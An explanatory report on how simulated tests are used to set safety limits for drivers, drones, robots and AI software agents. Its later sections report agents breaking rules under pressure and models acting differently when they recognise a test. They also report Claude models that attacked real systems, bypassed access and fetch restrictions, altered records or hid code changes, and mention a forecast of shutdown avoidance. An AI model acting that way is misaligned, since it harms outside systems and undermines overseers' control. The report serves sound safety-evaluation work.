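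In both meta-analyses, drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues also found faster takeovers in urgent situations and slower ones in traffic, but Sekadakis and Yannis found the reverse for both. A designer therefore can't safely use a correction for traffic or urgency from either study without testing it on the system in question.

Very long budgets are also a problem, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will take in this situation and adds a buffer. With their average buffer of 6 seconds, a driver predicted to need 2 seconds to take over would get 8, and one looking at a phone and predicted to need 5 would get 11. The buffer must also absorb errors in the prediction, and they acknowledge that researchers have barely studied how large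 it should be for different drivers.

### Remote pilots and repeated advisories

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for large drones. It first indicates which headings and climb rates to avoid in order to stay well clear of other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues an urgent advisory, such as "turn left" or "climb". In *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (2020), Rorie, Smith and colleagues tested it with 16 active drone pilots, who flew a simulated drone through airspace managed by retired air traffic controllers.

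The pilots took about 17 seconds on average to act on the early guidance, including time spent talking to a controller. This was fast enough for aircraft that broadcast their position, which the drone could detect 20 nautical miles away, but too slow for aircraft that only the drone's radar could detect, at up to 6.7 miles. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)*, a NASA results briefing (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020), reports that the early alert for these radar-only aircraft lasted only about 16 seconds before an urgent advisory replaced it. In 37 of 65 such encounters, the urgent advisory came before the pilot had manoeuvred. Pilots lost well clear in 35% of the radar-only encounters that began with an early alert, compared with 5% for aircraft that broadcast their position.

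Pilots responded to the first urgent advisory in 2.9 seconds on average, and 97% of responses met the five-second requirement. For later advisories, 70% of responses met the 2.5-second requirement, but a minority of slow responses raised the average to 2.7 seconds.

These fast response times depended on the control station. In an earlier trial, pilots took more than 7 seconds to follow turn advisories, so the researchers made the station fill in the advised heading automatically, and the pilot only had to click "Send". A threshold based on three-second responses would be unsafe at a station without this feature.

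ACAS Xu typically gave four or five headings in one encounter. Pilots followed most first advisories but only about half of the later heading changes during a turn, and fewer than half from the fourth update on. The station did not announce the new headings aloud, and pilots explained that they were already turning in the right direction. So they were still following the general instruction to turn left or right. But a simulation in which the pilot follows every new heading exactly will overestimate how closely a real drone keeps to the advised path.

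Frequent alerts can also slow pilots' responses. In *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, Rorie, Monk and colleagues tested an earlier alerting system near an airport, where aircraft often fly close together safely. Of 249 aircraft that set off alerts without being part of a planned conflict, only 26 came inside the well-clear boundary. Pilots with the full set of alerts took about 18 seconds to respond to a warning, compared with 10 in earlier tests away from airports, and hesitation was the most common cause of lost separation. Some of the difference in response time may be due to the busier airspace near airports. Removing some alert levels from the display did not significantly help, and the researchers concluded that the boundary was too large for use near airports.

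### Changing the simulated pilot

Fast simulations of thousands of encounters can't include a real pilot, so testers use a pilot model. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, varied this model to see how much the results depended on it. They simulated 72 encounters in which two drones, both with ACAS Xu, were on collision courses. The modelled pilots either acted without consulting a controller, usually manoeuvring 4.5 seconds after receiving guidance, or consulted one first, usually manoeuvring after 14.5 seconds. They ran each encounter once with perfect sensors and ten times with realistic sensor errors.

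| How both pilots follow the early guidance | Delay | Lost well clear, perfect sensors | Lost well clear, sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning and climbing or descending | Short | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Turning and climbing or descending | Long | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Climbing or descending only | Short | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| Climbing or descending only | Long | 23.6% | 13.5% |
| Turning only | Short | 16.7% | 13.8% |
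| Turning only | Long | 27.8% | 21.4% |

With perfect sensors, slow pilots who only turned had ten times the loss rate of quick pilots who used both kinds of manoeuvre. The drones, encounters and alerting software were the same.

Sensor errors reduced the loss rate in every row, perhaps partly because identical software gave the two drones mirror-image guidance and small errors broke the symmetry. However, when quick pilots followed urgent advisories only by turning, sensor errors led to near mid-air collisions that did not occur with perfect sensors.

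In one encounter, the drones flew at 120 knots on courses 45 degrees apart, one climbing and the other descending. With long delays, they weaved a little and passed each other. With short delays, both turned away and began to return to their routes as soon as the guidance allowed. This brought them into conflict again, and they turned away again. They were still doing this when the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have passed. Engineers call this livelock, because both systems keep acting but neither finishes its task. When the researchers added sensor errors, the drones escaped the livelock in seven of ten runs.

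Real pilots or controllers would probably notice the pattern and break it. The model also left out the right-of-way rules that require one aircraft to give way in some encounters, and 72 simple encounters are far from a full safety assessment. But the results show a serious risk in tuning a threshold using one pilot model. Suppose a designer tolerates a loss of well clear in 3% of encounters. With the quick pilots in the first row, the rate is 2.8% and the alert timing passes. If both pilots take the long delay in one encounter in ten, the rate rises to 3.5% and the same timing fails.

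The designer has to test a range of pilot delays, include pilots who ignore some advisories, and check that the threshold holds across all these cases. Testing only the slowest pilot would miss the livelock, which occurred with the quicker ones. Stroeve reports in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that earlier validation studies considered variation in pilots and sensor errors only to a limited extent.

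In a later study, *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025), Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, including Stroeve, tried to remove the cause of the livelock. They gave the software each aircraft's planned route so that it could plan the return to course as well as the escape. They tested fixed delays of 1, 4 and 12 seconds, and random delays from a skewed distribution with a mean of 4 seconds. Their method outperformed ACAS Xu with both kinds of delay, but it needs aircraft to share their routes.

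### Robots that learn when to ask

A drone can base its threshold on distance or time, but a household robot often needs help for a different reason, such as an ambiguous instruction. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which one to use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help.

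A language model first proposes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities are often badly wrong, so the researchers calibrated the robot on 400 example situations for which they knew the correct action:

1. Record the probability that the model gave to the correct action in each example.
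2. Sort the 400 probabilities from lowest to highest.
3. For a target success rate of 85%, take the 60th lowest as the threshold.
4. In a new situation, keep every option whose probability is at or above the threshold.
5. Act if exactly one option remains, and otherwise ask a person to choose.

The correct action fell below the threshold in 59 of the 400 calibration examples, just under 15%. Conformal methods imply that it should do so about as rarely in new situations of the same kind. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter threshold to have 99% confidence in the guarantee for the particular examples they had drawn. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, both options remain and the robot asks a person. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9 and the metal bowl 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

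When a task has several steps, each example is a whole task, scored by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. The guarantee then holds for the whole task, even though each action affects what the robot sees next.

The researchers tried the method on a robot arm sorting toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target success | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
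|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, no help | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

In both tests, KnowNo chose the right plan at close to its target rate. In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because it sometimes chose the right action but failed to carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its chosen action and that the person always answers correctly.

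The robot also asked for help very often. A simpler method without calibration needed even more help to plan equally well, asking in 72% of steps when sorting food. On the kitchen tasks, calibration still let KnowNo reach its planning target with GPT-3.5, an older, weaker language model that tended to favour certain answer letters, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

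Newer methods let the robot do more than act or ask. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and includes "none of the above" among its options. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. This last option addresses the kitchen robot's weakness, because a clearer instruction doesn't help a robot that can't perform the task. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model.

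Other researchers have the machine limit its own actions instead of calling a person. In *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026), an uncertain robot carries out only the first part of its planned movement, or none of it. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle apply a similar rule to assistive devices in *When to Act* (2026). The devices help only when they are confident about what the user is trying to do, and otherwise hold still. This works when holding still is safe, which it isn't for a drone in the path of another aircraft.

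*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the assumption behind conformal methods is less plausible when a system takes a series of actions. It also recommends calibrating separately for decisions that could lead to more or less serious failures. By that reasoning, the kitchen robot should have a stricter threshold for putting a bowl in the microwave than for putting an apple in a drawer.

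### When a whole fleet asks at once

All these experiments gave each machine its own helper. A company with many vehicles shares a small team of helpers among them, and the number it keeps busy is

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles each make about one request per hour, and requests take 30 seconds on average. This keeps an average of 8.3 helpers busy. Nine helpers could handle the average load, but requests arrive at random and some take longer than others. Under the standard queueing model, about 61% of vehicles would wait more than ten seconds for an answer. With 14 helpers, fewer than 1% would. The company therefore has to plan staffing around long waits as well as average demand, and the designer has to allow for slow responses.

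Waiting for a helper also leaves the helper less time to answer. If a vehicle calls 12 seconds before it needs an answer and waits 10 seconds for a helper, the helper has 2 seconds left.

Suppose an engineer tests a more cautious threshold on one simulated vehicle. The vehicle makes two requests an hour instead of one, and the simulation shows fewer collisions because its simulated helper always answers immediately. Across the fleet, handling all the requests would take 16.7 helpers. With 14, the queue would grow until about 160 of the 1,000 vehicles were waiting or getting help. If waiting vehicles stop in traffic, the cautious threshold could cause more harm than it prevents.

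A tenfold surge needs 83 helpers. With only 14, more than 200 vehicles would be waiting or getting help after two minutes. The number would level off at about 830, and only because waiting vehicles make no new requests. Such surges are plausible because vehicles in one city share the same weather, maps and traffic lights, as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed. A simulation that draws each vehicle's problems independently would almost never produce such a surge.

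To test the threshold for a fleet, the engineer has to simulate the vehicles together with their helpers, include events that affect many vehicles at once, and count a late answer as a failure. The company could keep 83 helpers on duty, but about 75 of them would normally have nothing to do. It could also design the vehicles to handle the most likely causes of a surge without calling a helper, but then the engineer has to test how safely they do it.

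## Tests of AI software agents in simulated workplaces

An AI software agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, files, a payment service or a code editor. It can pay the wrong supplier, send a confidential file to a stranger or delete a customer's records. Engineers test such an agent in a simulated office, much as they test a drone or a car in simulation.

### How an imitation office works

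A software agent acts by writing a tool call, a short text that names a tool and an action, such as paying a $620 invoice. In ordinary use, a program passes the call to a real payment service. In a test, the call goes to an imitation service, which changes a balance in a practice database and returns the kind of reply a bank would send. The tester also invents the organisation the agent works in, with colleagues, suppliers, old emails and written rules.

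After each run, the tester checks the final state of the office, for example whether the agent paid the right invoice. The tester also needs to check the log of tool calls, because an agent can pay the right invoice after reading personnel files it had no reason to open. For this reason, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends measuring both the outcome and the process.

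For an agent that orders office supplies, such tests can inform four kinds of limit.

| Limit | What the tester varies | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The tools and folders open to the agent | Tasks that fail without a tool, and misuse of the tool when the agent has it |
| Spending cap | The monthly maximum | Legitimate orders that the cap blocks, and money lost below it |
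| Length of unsupervised work | The number of steps between human checks | Harmful actions before the next check |
| Actions that need approval | The order value above which the agent must ask | Bad orders that go through, and needless requests |

Software outside the agent can enforce permissions and spending caps. If the payment service refuses any order that would take the month's total above $5,000, the agent can't spend more than that. The simulation is then needed mainly to measure how much legitimate work the cap would block. A cap that exists only as an instruction to the agent is much weaker because the agent may ignore it.

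How long an agent can be left unsupervised depends on how often its steps cause harm. If 1 step in 1,000 is harmful, the agent completes 50 steps without harm 95% of the time, but 500 steps only 61% of the time. An owner who tolerates harm in 5% of unsupervised stretches would therefore require a check about every 50 steps. This assumes a constant error rate throughout the task.

### From 750 cases to an escalation threshold

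*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) carried out the whole procedure for one kind of approval, using agents that audited hospital records. In one scenario, the agent had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It used search tools to find the time of the scan and the relevant blood tests, applied the clinical definition, and answered "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", along with its confidence as a percentage.

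The researchers wanted to find the confidence below which a clinician should review the answer. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run 16 agents on the same 750 cases and save every answer and confidence.
2. Divide the cases at random into 375 for choosing the threshold and 375 for checking it.
3. Set a target for the share of correct answers after review, such as 76%.
4. In the first 375 cases, find the threshold that needs the fewest reviews while reaching 81%, five points above the target.
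5. Freeze that threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases. The agent qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its score is at least 76%.

The share of correct answers after review is

R = A × (accuracy of accepted answers) + (1 − A) × (accuracy of reviewers)

where A is the share of answers that the agent gives without review. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time.

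Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. If the clinician had reviewed answers at random, both agents would have needed about 48% of their answers reviewed to reach the 81% used in step 4. Both agents' stated confidence therefore helped identify their errors, and Sonnet 5's helped more. In 1,000 audits, Sonnet 5 would need about 96 fewer reviews than GPT-5.4.

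Under the proposed limit for Sonnet 5, the hospital would accept answers at or above the frozen threshold and send the rest, about 30%, to a clinician. It could then expect at least 76% of final answers to be right, but only if its clinicians are as accurate as the researchers assumed. If they were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the overall score would fall by about three points for Sonnet 5 and four for GPT-5.4, which is most of the five-point margin. No threshold can bring the score above 90%, because clinicians also make errors, so a hospital that wants 95% needs more accurate clinicians as well as a better agent.

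The researchers could test every threshold on the same saved answers because the review came after the agent had finished. This doesn't work when a person can interrupt the agent. If a manager refuses a $620 order, the agent may look for a cheaper supplier, give up, or split the order into two $310 orders that need no approval. To find out which, the tester has to run the agent again for each candidate threshold.

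Choosing a limit after seeing the results causes selection bias here too. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigated 60 cases that a simpler program had already classified, 43 of them correctly. The agent corrected two of the program's verdicts but changed six correct ones to wrong ones, often with a convincing written explanation. After looking at the errors, the researchers devised an escalation rule that would have sent two of the 60 cases to a person. The agent had made 21 errors, so at least 19 would have remained. The rule may do even worse on new cases, because the researchers fitted it to these 60.

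### Long tasks, unreliable tools and conflicting rules

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested agents in a simulated travel-planning environment where they had to stay within a budget and follow other rules. Standard tests of this kind take 10 to 20 steps. One variant extended the task to more than 50 steps without feedback or human help. Another made the tools unreliable, with temporary errors, incomplete results and small formatting faults.

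Both changes reduced the share of rules that the agents followed, even though nobody had tried to trick them. Compliance with explicit requirements, such as the budget, fell more than compliance with common-sense ones. An owner therefore can't use an error rate from 20-step tests to approve 50 steps of unsupervised work, even though the calculation with a constant error rate would suggest otherwise.

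In their main experiment, Jiang and Tang created conflicts between the rules and the goal. One agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After several searches, the agent booked a flight "as an exception". When the request contained no urgent language, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

The table shows the average share of rule checks that agents passed and the share of goals they reached. A goal counted as reached even if the agent broke a rule on the way. When a task was impossible within the rules, a justified refusal counted as success.

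| Agent | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o, with repeated safety instructions | 68.3% | 51.1% | 61.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o, told to check its own plan | 70.9% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o, with the planner shielded from pressure | 70.7% | 56.1% | 62.9% | 63.2% |
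| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-4o completed more goals under pressure, so a tester who looked only at completed goals would conclude that it performed better. Neither repeating the rules nor asking the agent to check its plan helped. Shielding the planning software from urgent messages and tool failures raised GPT-4o's high-pressure score by less than two points, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.8% to 55.8%.

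Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because the model can make better excuses. Their evidence is thin, since GPT-4o's score fell by 18.0 points under pressure with self-checking and 16.6 without it. The models are also old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The practical lesson is to enforce important rules outside the model. If the traveller must not fly, the agent shouldn't have access to a tool that books flights.

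Another way to allow longer tasks is to have separate software watch the agent and step in when it gets stuck. *Sentry* (2026) tests software that does this. Two members of the research team labelled 200 stretches of agent work according to whether the agent needed help, and Sentry made the right decision in 86.0% of them. Of its 113 interventions, 85.8% helped. The 28 wrong decisions could be missed failures or needless interventions, and an owner would need to know how many of each there were to decide how long to leave the agent alone.

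The position of the first error is also useful for this decision. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) includes it among its measures in a simulation that compares three escalation thresholds for an agent sorting 5,000 invented legal documents. The other measures include the share of confidential documents that the agent would wrongly release and the share it sends to a lawyer. If most first errors came after step 30, for example, a check at step 25 would take little time and prevent many of them.

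### Scenarios from industry rules

Testers who invent scenarios themselves tend to forget some of the rules. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) instead generate scenarios from a structured database of an industry's concepts and regulations. They first define the agent's permissions, fields of work, safety rules, legal constraints and level of autonomy. For example, a compliance agent in finance may flag suspicious transactions, file official reports and escalate cases, but may not approve loans or make trades.

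The paper distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the first, the agent only makes suggestions. At the second, it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At the third, it acts within set bounds and escalates when its confidence is low. At the fourth, it acts alone and reports afterwards. The paper requires more scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level, but lets engineers choose the numbers.

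For each regulation, the method produces at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a breach. It adds cases just above and just below any numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 reporting threshold in US rules against money laundering. Other scenarios test whether someone can talk the agent into doing something it isn't permitted to do.

Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. Their method covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method that pairs invented user types with task types. But their method's advantage over simply asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers used a language model to judge coverage and left comparison with human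 judges for later work.

Even the better method produced no scenario for more than half of the requirements, so an agent could pass every test and still break many rules. An owner could use the list of uncovered requirements to decide which actions need human approval until those requirements have tests.

Specialised scenarios can find faults that general ones miss. At a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation tests showed that the cause was a setting that removed accent marks from Vietnamese names, a fault that a test with English names would not have revealed.

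### Intervention thresholds from 30 scenarios

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system of government for online economies in which agents with different owners trade and work together. Human adjudicators can freeze an agent that behaves suspiciously. In the planned experiments, with up to 1,000 agents, a program replaces the adjudicators and decides when to intervene.

Ruan and Zhang set the program's two thresholds, 0.8 and 0.6, using 30 labelled scenarios. Fifteen were true positives (real problems that called for intervention), ten were false positives, and five were ambiguous.

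Even if the program caught all 15 real problems, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 18% at 95% confidence, because a program that misses 18% of problems would catch all 15 about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵). By the same calculation, if it dismissed all ten false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. These bounds are also optimistic, because the same scenarios were used to set the thresholds.

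Ruan and Zhang say they have not validated the program on new types of attack. They describe its recovery rate as an upper bound on what real adjudicators would achieve, since the program applies thresholds fitted to known answers and is unaffected by fatigue. They plan to have three people judge 50 alerts for comparison. Even with agreement on all 50, the disagreement rate across alerts in general could still be 6%.

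AgentCity has a separate threshold to guard against corrupt or careless adjudicators, which raises an alert when one approves more than 20 actions in a row. Ruan and Zhang estimate that an honest adjudicator who approves 85% of actions has a 3.9% chance of triggering a false alert in 30 days. The estimate rises to 24.4% for one who approves 95%, so they recommend setting the threshold from behaviour observed in a pilot.

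Both figures are probably too low for a busy adjudicator. The 3.9% is the chance that one particular sequence of 20 decisions contains only approvals. Someone who makes 100 decisions in 30 days and approves 85% of them has a roughly 40% chance of approving 20 in a row at some point.

Large tests can produce thousands of logs, too many for people to read and label, so testers often use a language model as a judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within permitted boundaries, compared its judge with five people on 100 runs. The people were unanimous on 68 runs, and the judge gave the same verdict on 67 of those. In a second sample, the judge caught all 36 violations that an expert found, but 14 of the 50 runs it flagged were harmless. With only 36 violations in the sample, the judge's true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%, by the calculation used for AgentCity.

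### From a thousand tests to a million uses

By the 3/n rule, an agent that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail 3,000 times in a million tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

The elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful output each time the model answers it. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly produce no harmful output in a single test, but the tester can estimate its probability by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.

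The researchers then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 causes the failure with a probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least 0.001. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm by three-quarters. Repeating this step gives −2.25 for one prompt in 10,000, −1.69 for one in 100,000 and −1.27 for one in a million. The last logarithm corresponds to a probability of about 5%, so the tester should expect about one prompt in a million to cause the failure at least 5% of the time, although no prompt in the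 test came close to that rate.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

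They also tested misaligned actions, such as choosing to avoid being shut down. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability was off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not. Developers most need forecasts for these questions. A model may also act differently with real tools than it does when answering multiple-choice questions.

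A developer could use such a forecast to decide which actions need approval. If it suggests that the instructions of a few customers in every million will lead the agent to transfer money without permission, the developer can require approval for all transfers. But the forecast assumes that test prompts come from the same source as real ones, which may not hold because attackers adapt their prompts and customers find new uses for an agent. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of uses assumes that the curve continues well beyond the data.

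### When a model recognises a test

A language model may notice signs that it is in a test, such as an invented company name, an unusually tidy inbox or a contrived dilemma. If it then behaves differently, the test no longer measures what the agent will do in deployment.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of the test scenarios. The tester will measure a rate of about 0.1%. More runs will narrow the confidence interval around this wrong number. A limit based on it would allow ten times as many violations as the owner intended.

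Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse, because an action that would be harmful in reality may seem harmless in an exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and some of them attacked real systems.

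Anthropic tested how much the simulated setting affected Claude Mythos 5's behaviour by editing the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the simulated setting can't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic considers such actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack.

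Testers can use the same technique more widely by running a scenario twice and changing only the signs that it is a test. A difference in behaviour shows how much recognising the test affects the result. If there is no difference, the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

Testers can also make the tests more realistic. Chatrath and colleagues used cases in their natural proportions instead of a balanced set of puzzles. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or from a small trial release. A company could, for example, restore copies of its email and files as they were on a day last month and give the agent a task that an employee did that day. The imitation tools can return the recorded replies as long as the agent does what the employee did. If the agent writes to a different supplier, for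 example, the tester has to invent that supplier's reply, which may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

The Vietnamese bank used shadow mode, in which the agent works on live cases but its answers have no effect. The cases contain no invented details that could reveal to the agent that it is being tested. But shadow mode tests only decisions that don't depend on the results of earlier ones, so it is better suited to an agent that screens customers than to one that negotiates with them.

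Anthropic reports substantial progress on scenarios in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, but those scenarios are now well known, so testers need new ones to check whether later models have improved in general. Anthropic's newer case studies include agents that altered records or hid a change to code, so testers also need to inspect the records and code in the simulated office instead of relying on the agent's account.

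### Test environments that reached real systems

Giving agents real tools makes a test more realistic, but it also lets them harm systems outside the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a cybersecurity test environment connected to the internet. According to The Next Web, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do.

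In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases from its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
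- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

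A test environment therefore needs operating limits and escalation thresholds before the first run. The simplest limit is to block all outside connections and give the agent only imitation passwords and accounts. Testers should check the block by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, because telling the Claude models they had no internet access did not disconnect them. Limits inside individual tools also need testing, because a tool that checks only the address it receives will let through a short link that redirects to a page it would have refused.

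Anthropic has since added an escalation threshold. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox, its walled-off test environment. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none of these had compromised an outside system.

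Cutting off the web makes a test safer but less like real work, and perhaps easier for the model to recognise as a test. If an agent needs only a few websites, the tester can build working copies of them, including the forms. An agent that needs the open web is harder to test this way. Its owner could begin by letting it read pages but not submit anything, and require approval for each form until the agent has a longer record.

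## How well simulated results match reality

A test copy of a website, or a simulated road, aircraft or customer, may differ from the real one in ways its builder never noticed. These differences are known as the reality gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, distinguish between false confidence, when a simulator misses failures that happen in reality, and false alarms, when it produces failures that don't. False confidence leads to limits that are too loose, and false alarms lead to limits that are too tight.

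The warehouse robot's 5 m stopping distance left room for only a small difference between simulated and real behavior, so someone has to compare the simulator with the physical robot before relying on that limit.

### Where the gap comes from

| Source of error | Example | Can a staged physical test measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The simulated car turns more tightly than the real one | Yes, by sending both the same commands |
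| Sensors | The simulated camera has no glare or noise | Yes, for the light and weather on the day |
| Behaviour of people and other machines | Simulated customers are more patient than real ones | Partly, because a dummy or an actor follows a script |
| Frequency of scenarios | People step in front of the robot more often than the tester assumed | No, this takes records of ordinary operation |
| Scenarios nobody thought of | Every test leaves out a certain kind of obstacle | No, although a few turn up by accident |

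In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured errors in a simulator's physics by replaying the same steering commands on a small model car and its simulated twin. The real car's turning radius averaged 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was about 0.98 metres in both directions. An engineer who used this simulator to decide how close the car could get to an obstacle before swerving would have chosen too short a distance.

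The behaviour of other people is harder to reproduce in a test. A crash-test dummy can cross the road at a set moment, but a real pedestrian also watches the car and reacts to it. In tests of AI agents, a language model often plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with tests on real people, the simulations made agents look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix both errors. An agent that recognises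 a test and changes its behaviour widens the gap between simulated and real results.

An estimated collision rate can be far off if the assumed frequency of a hazard is wrong, even when everything else in the simulation is right. In the earlier importance sampling example, a person stepped suddenly into the robot's path in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. If the true figure is 3 in 1,000 and all collisions follow such steps, the robot will have three times as many collisions as the engineer estimated. A staged test can't reveal this error, because the tester decides how often the person steps out.

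Field trials may reveal scenarios that nobody thought of. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes how ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, used a program that searches a simulator for navigation failures. Field tests of the same navigation software exposed two new types of failure, and the company then used the program to look for simulated versions of them. In a survey of eight ANYbotics engineers, the main concern about the simulator was perception, including missing sensor noise and oversimplified obstacle shapes.

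### The same cases in simulation and in reality

Few researchers compare simulated and real results on the outcomes that matter most for setting an operating limit. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 34 reported a safety outcome such as a collision rate, and 91 reported no physical equipment.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) was an early comparison of simulation with tests of a full-size car. The car, a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and for how long. In 2% of the versions, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within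 2.5 metres of each other, which the researchers counted as unsafe.

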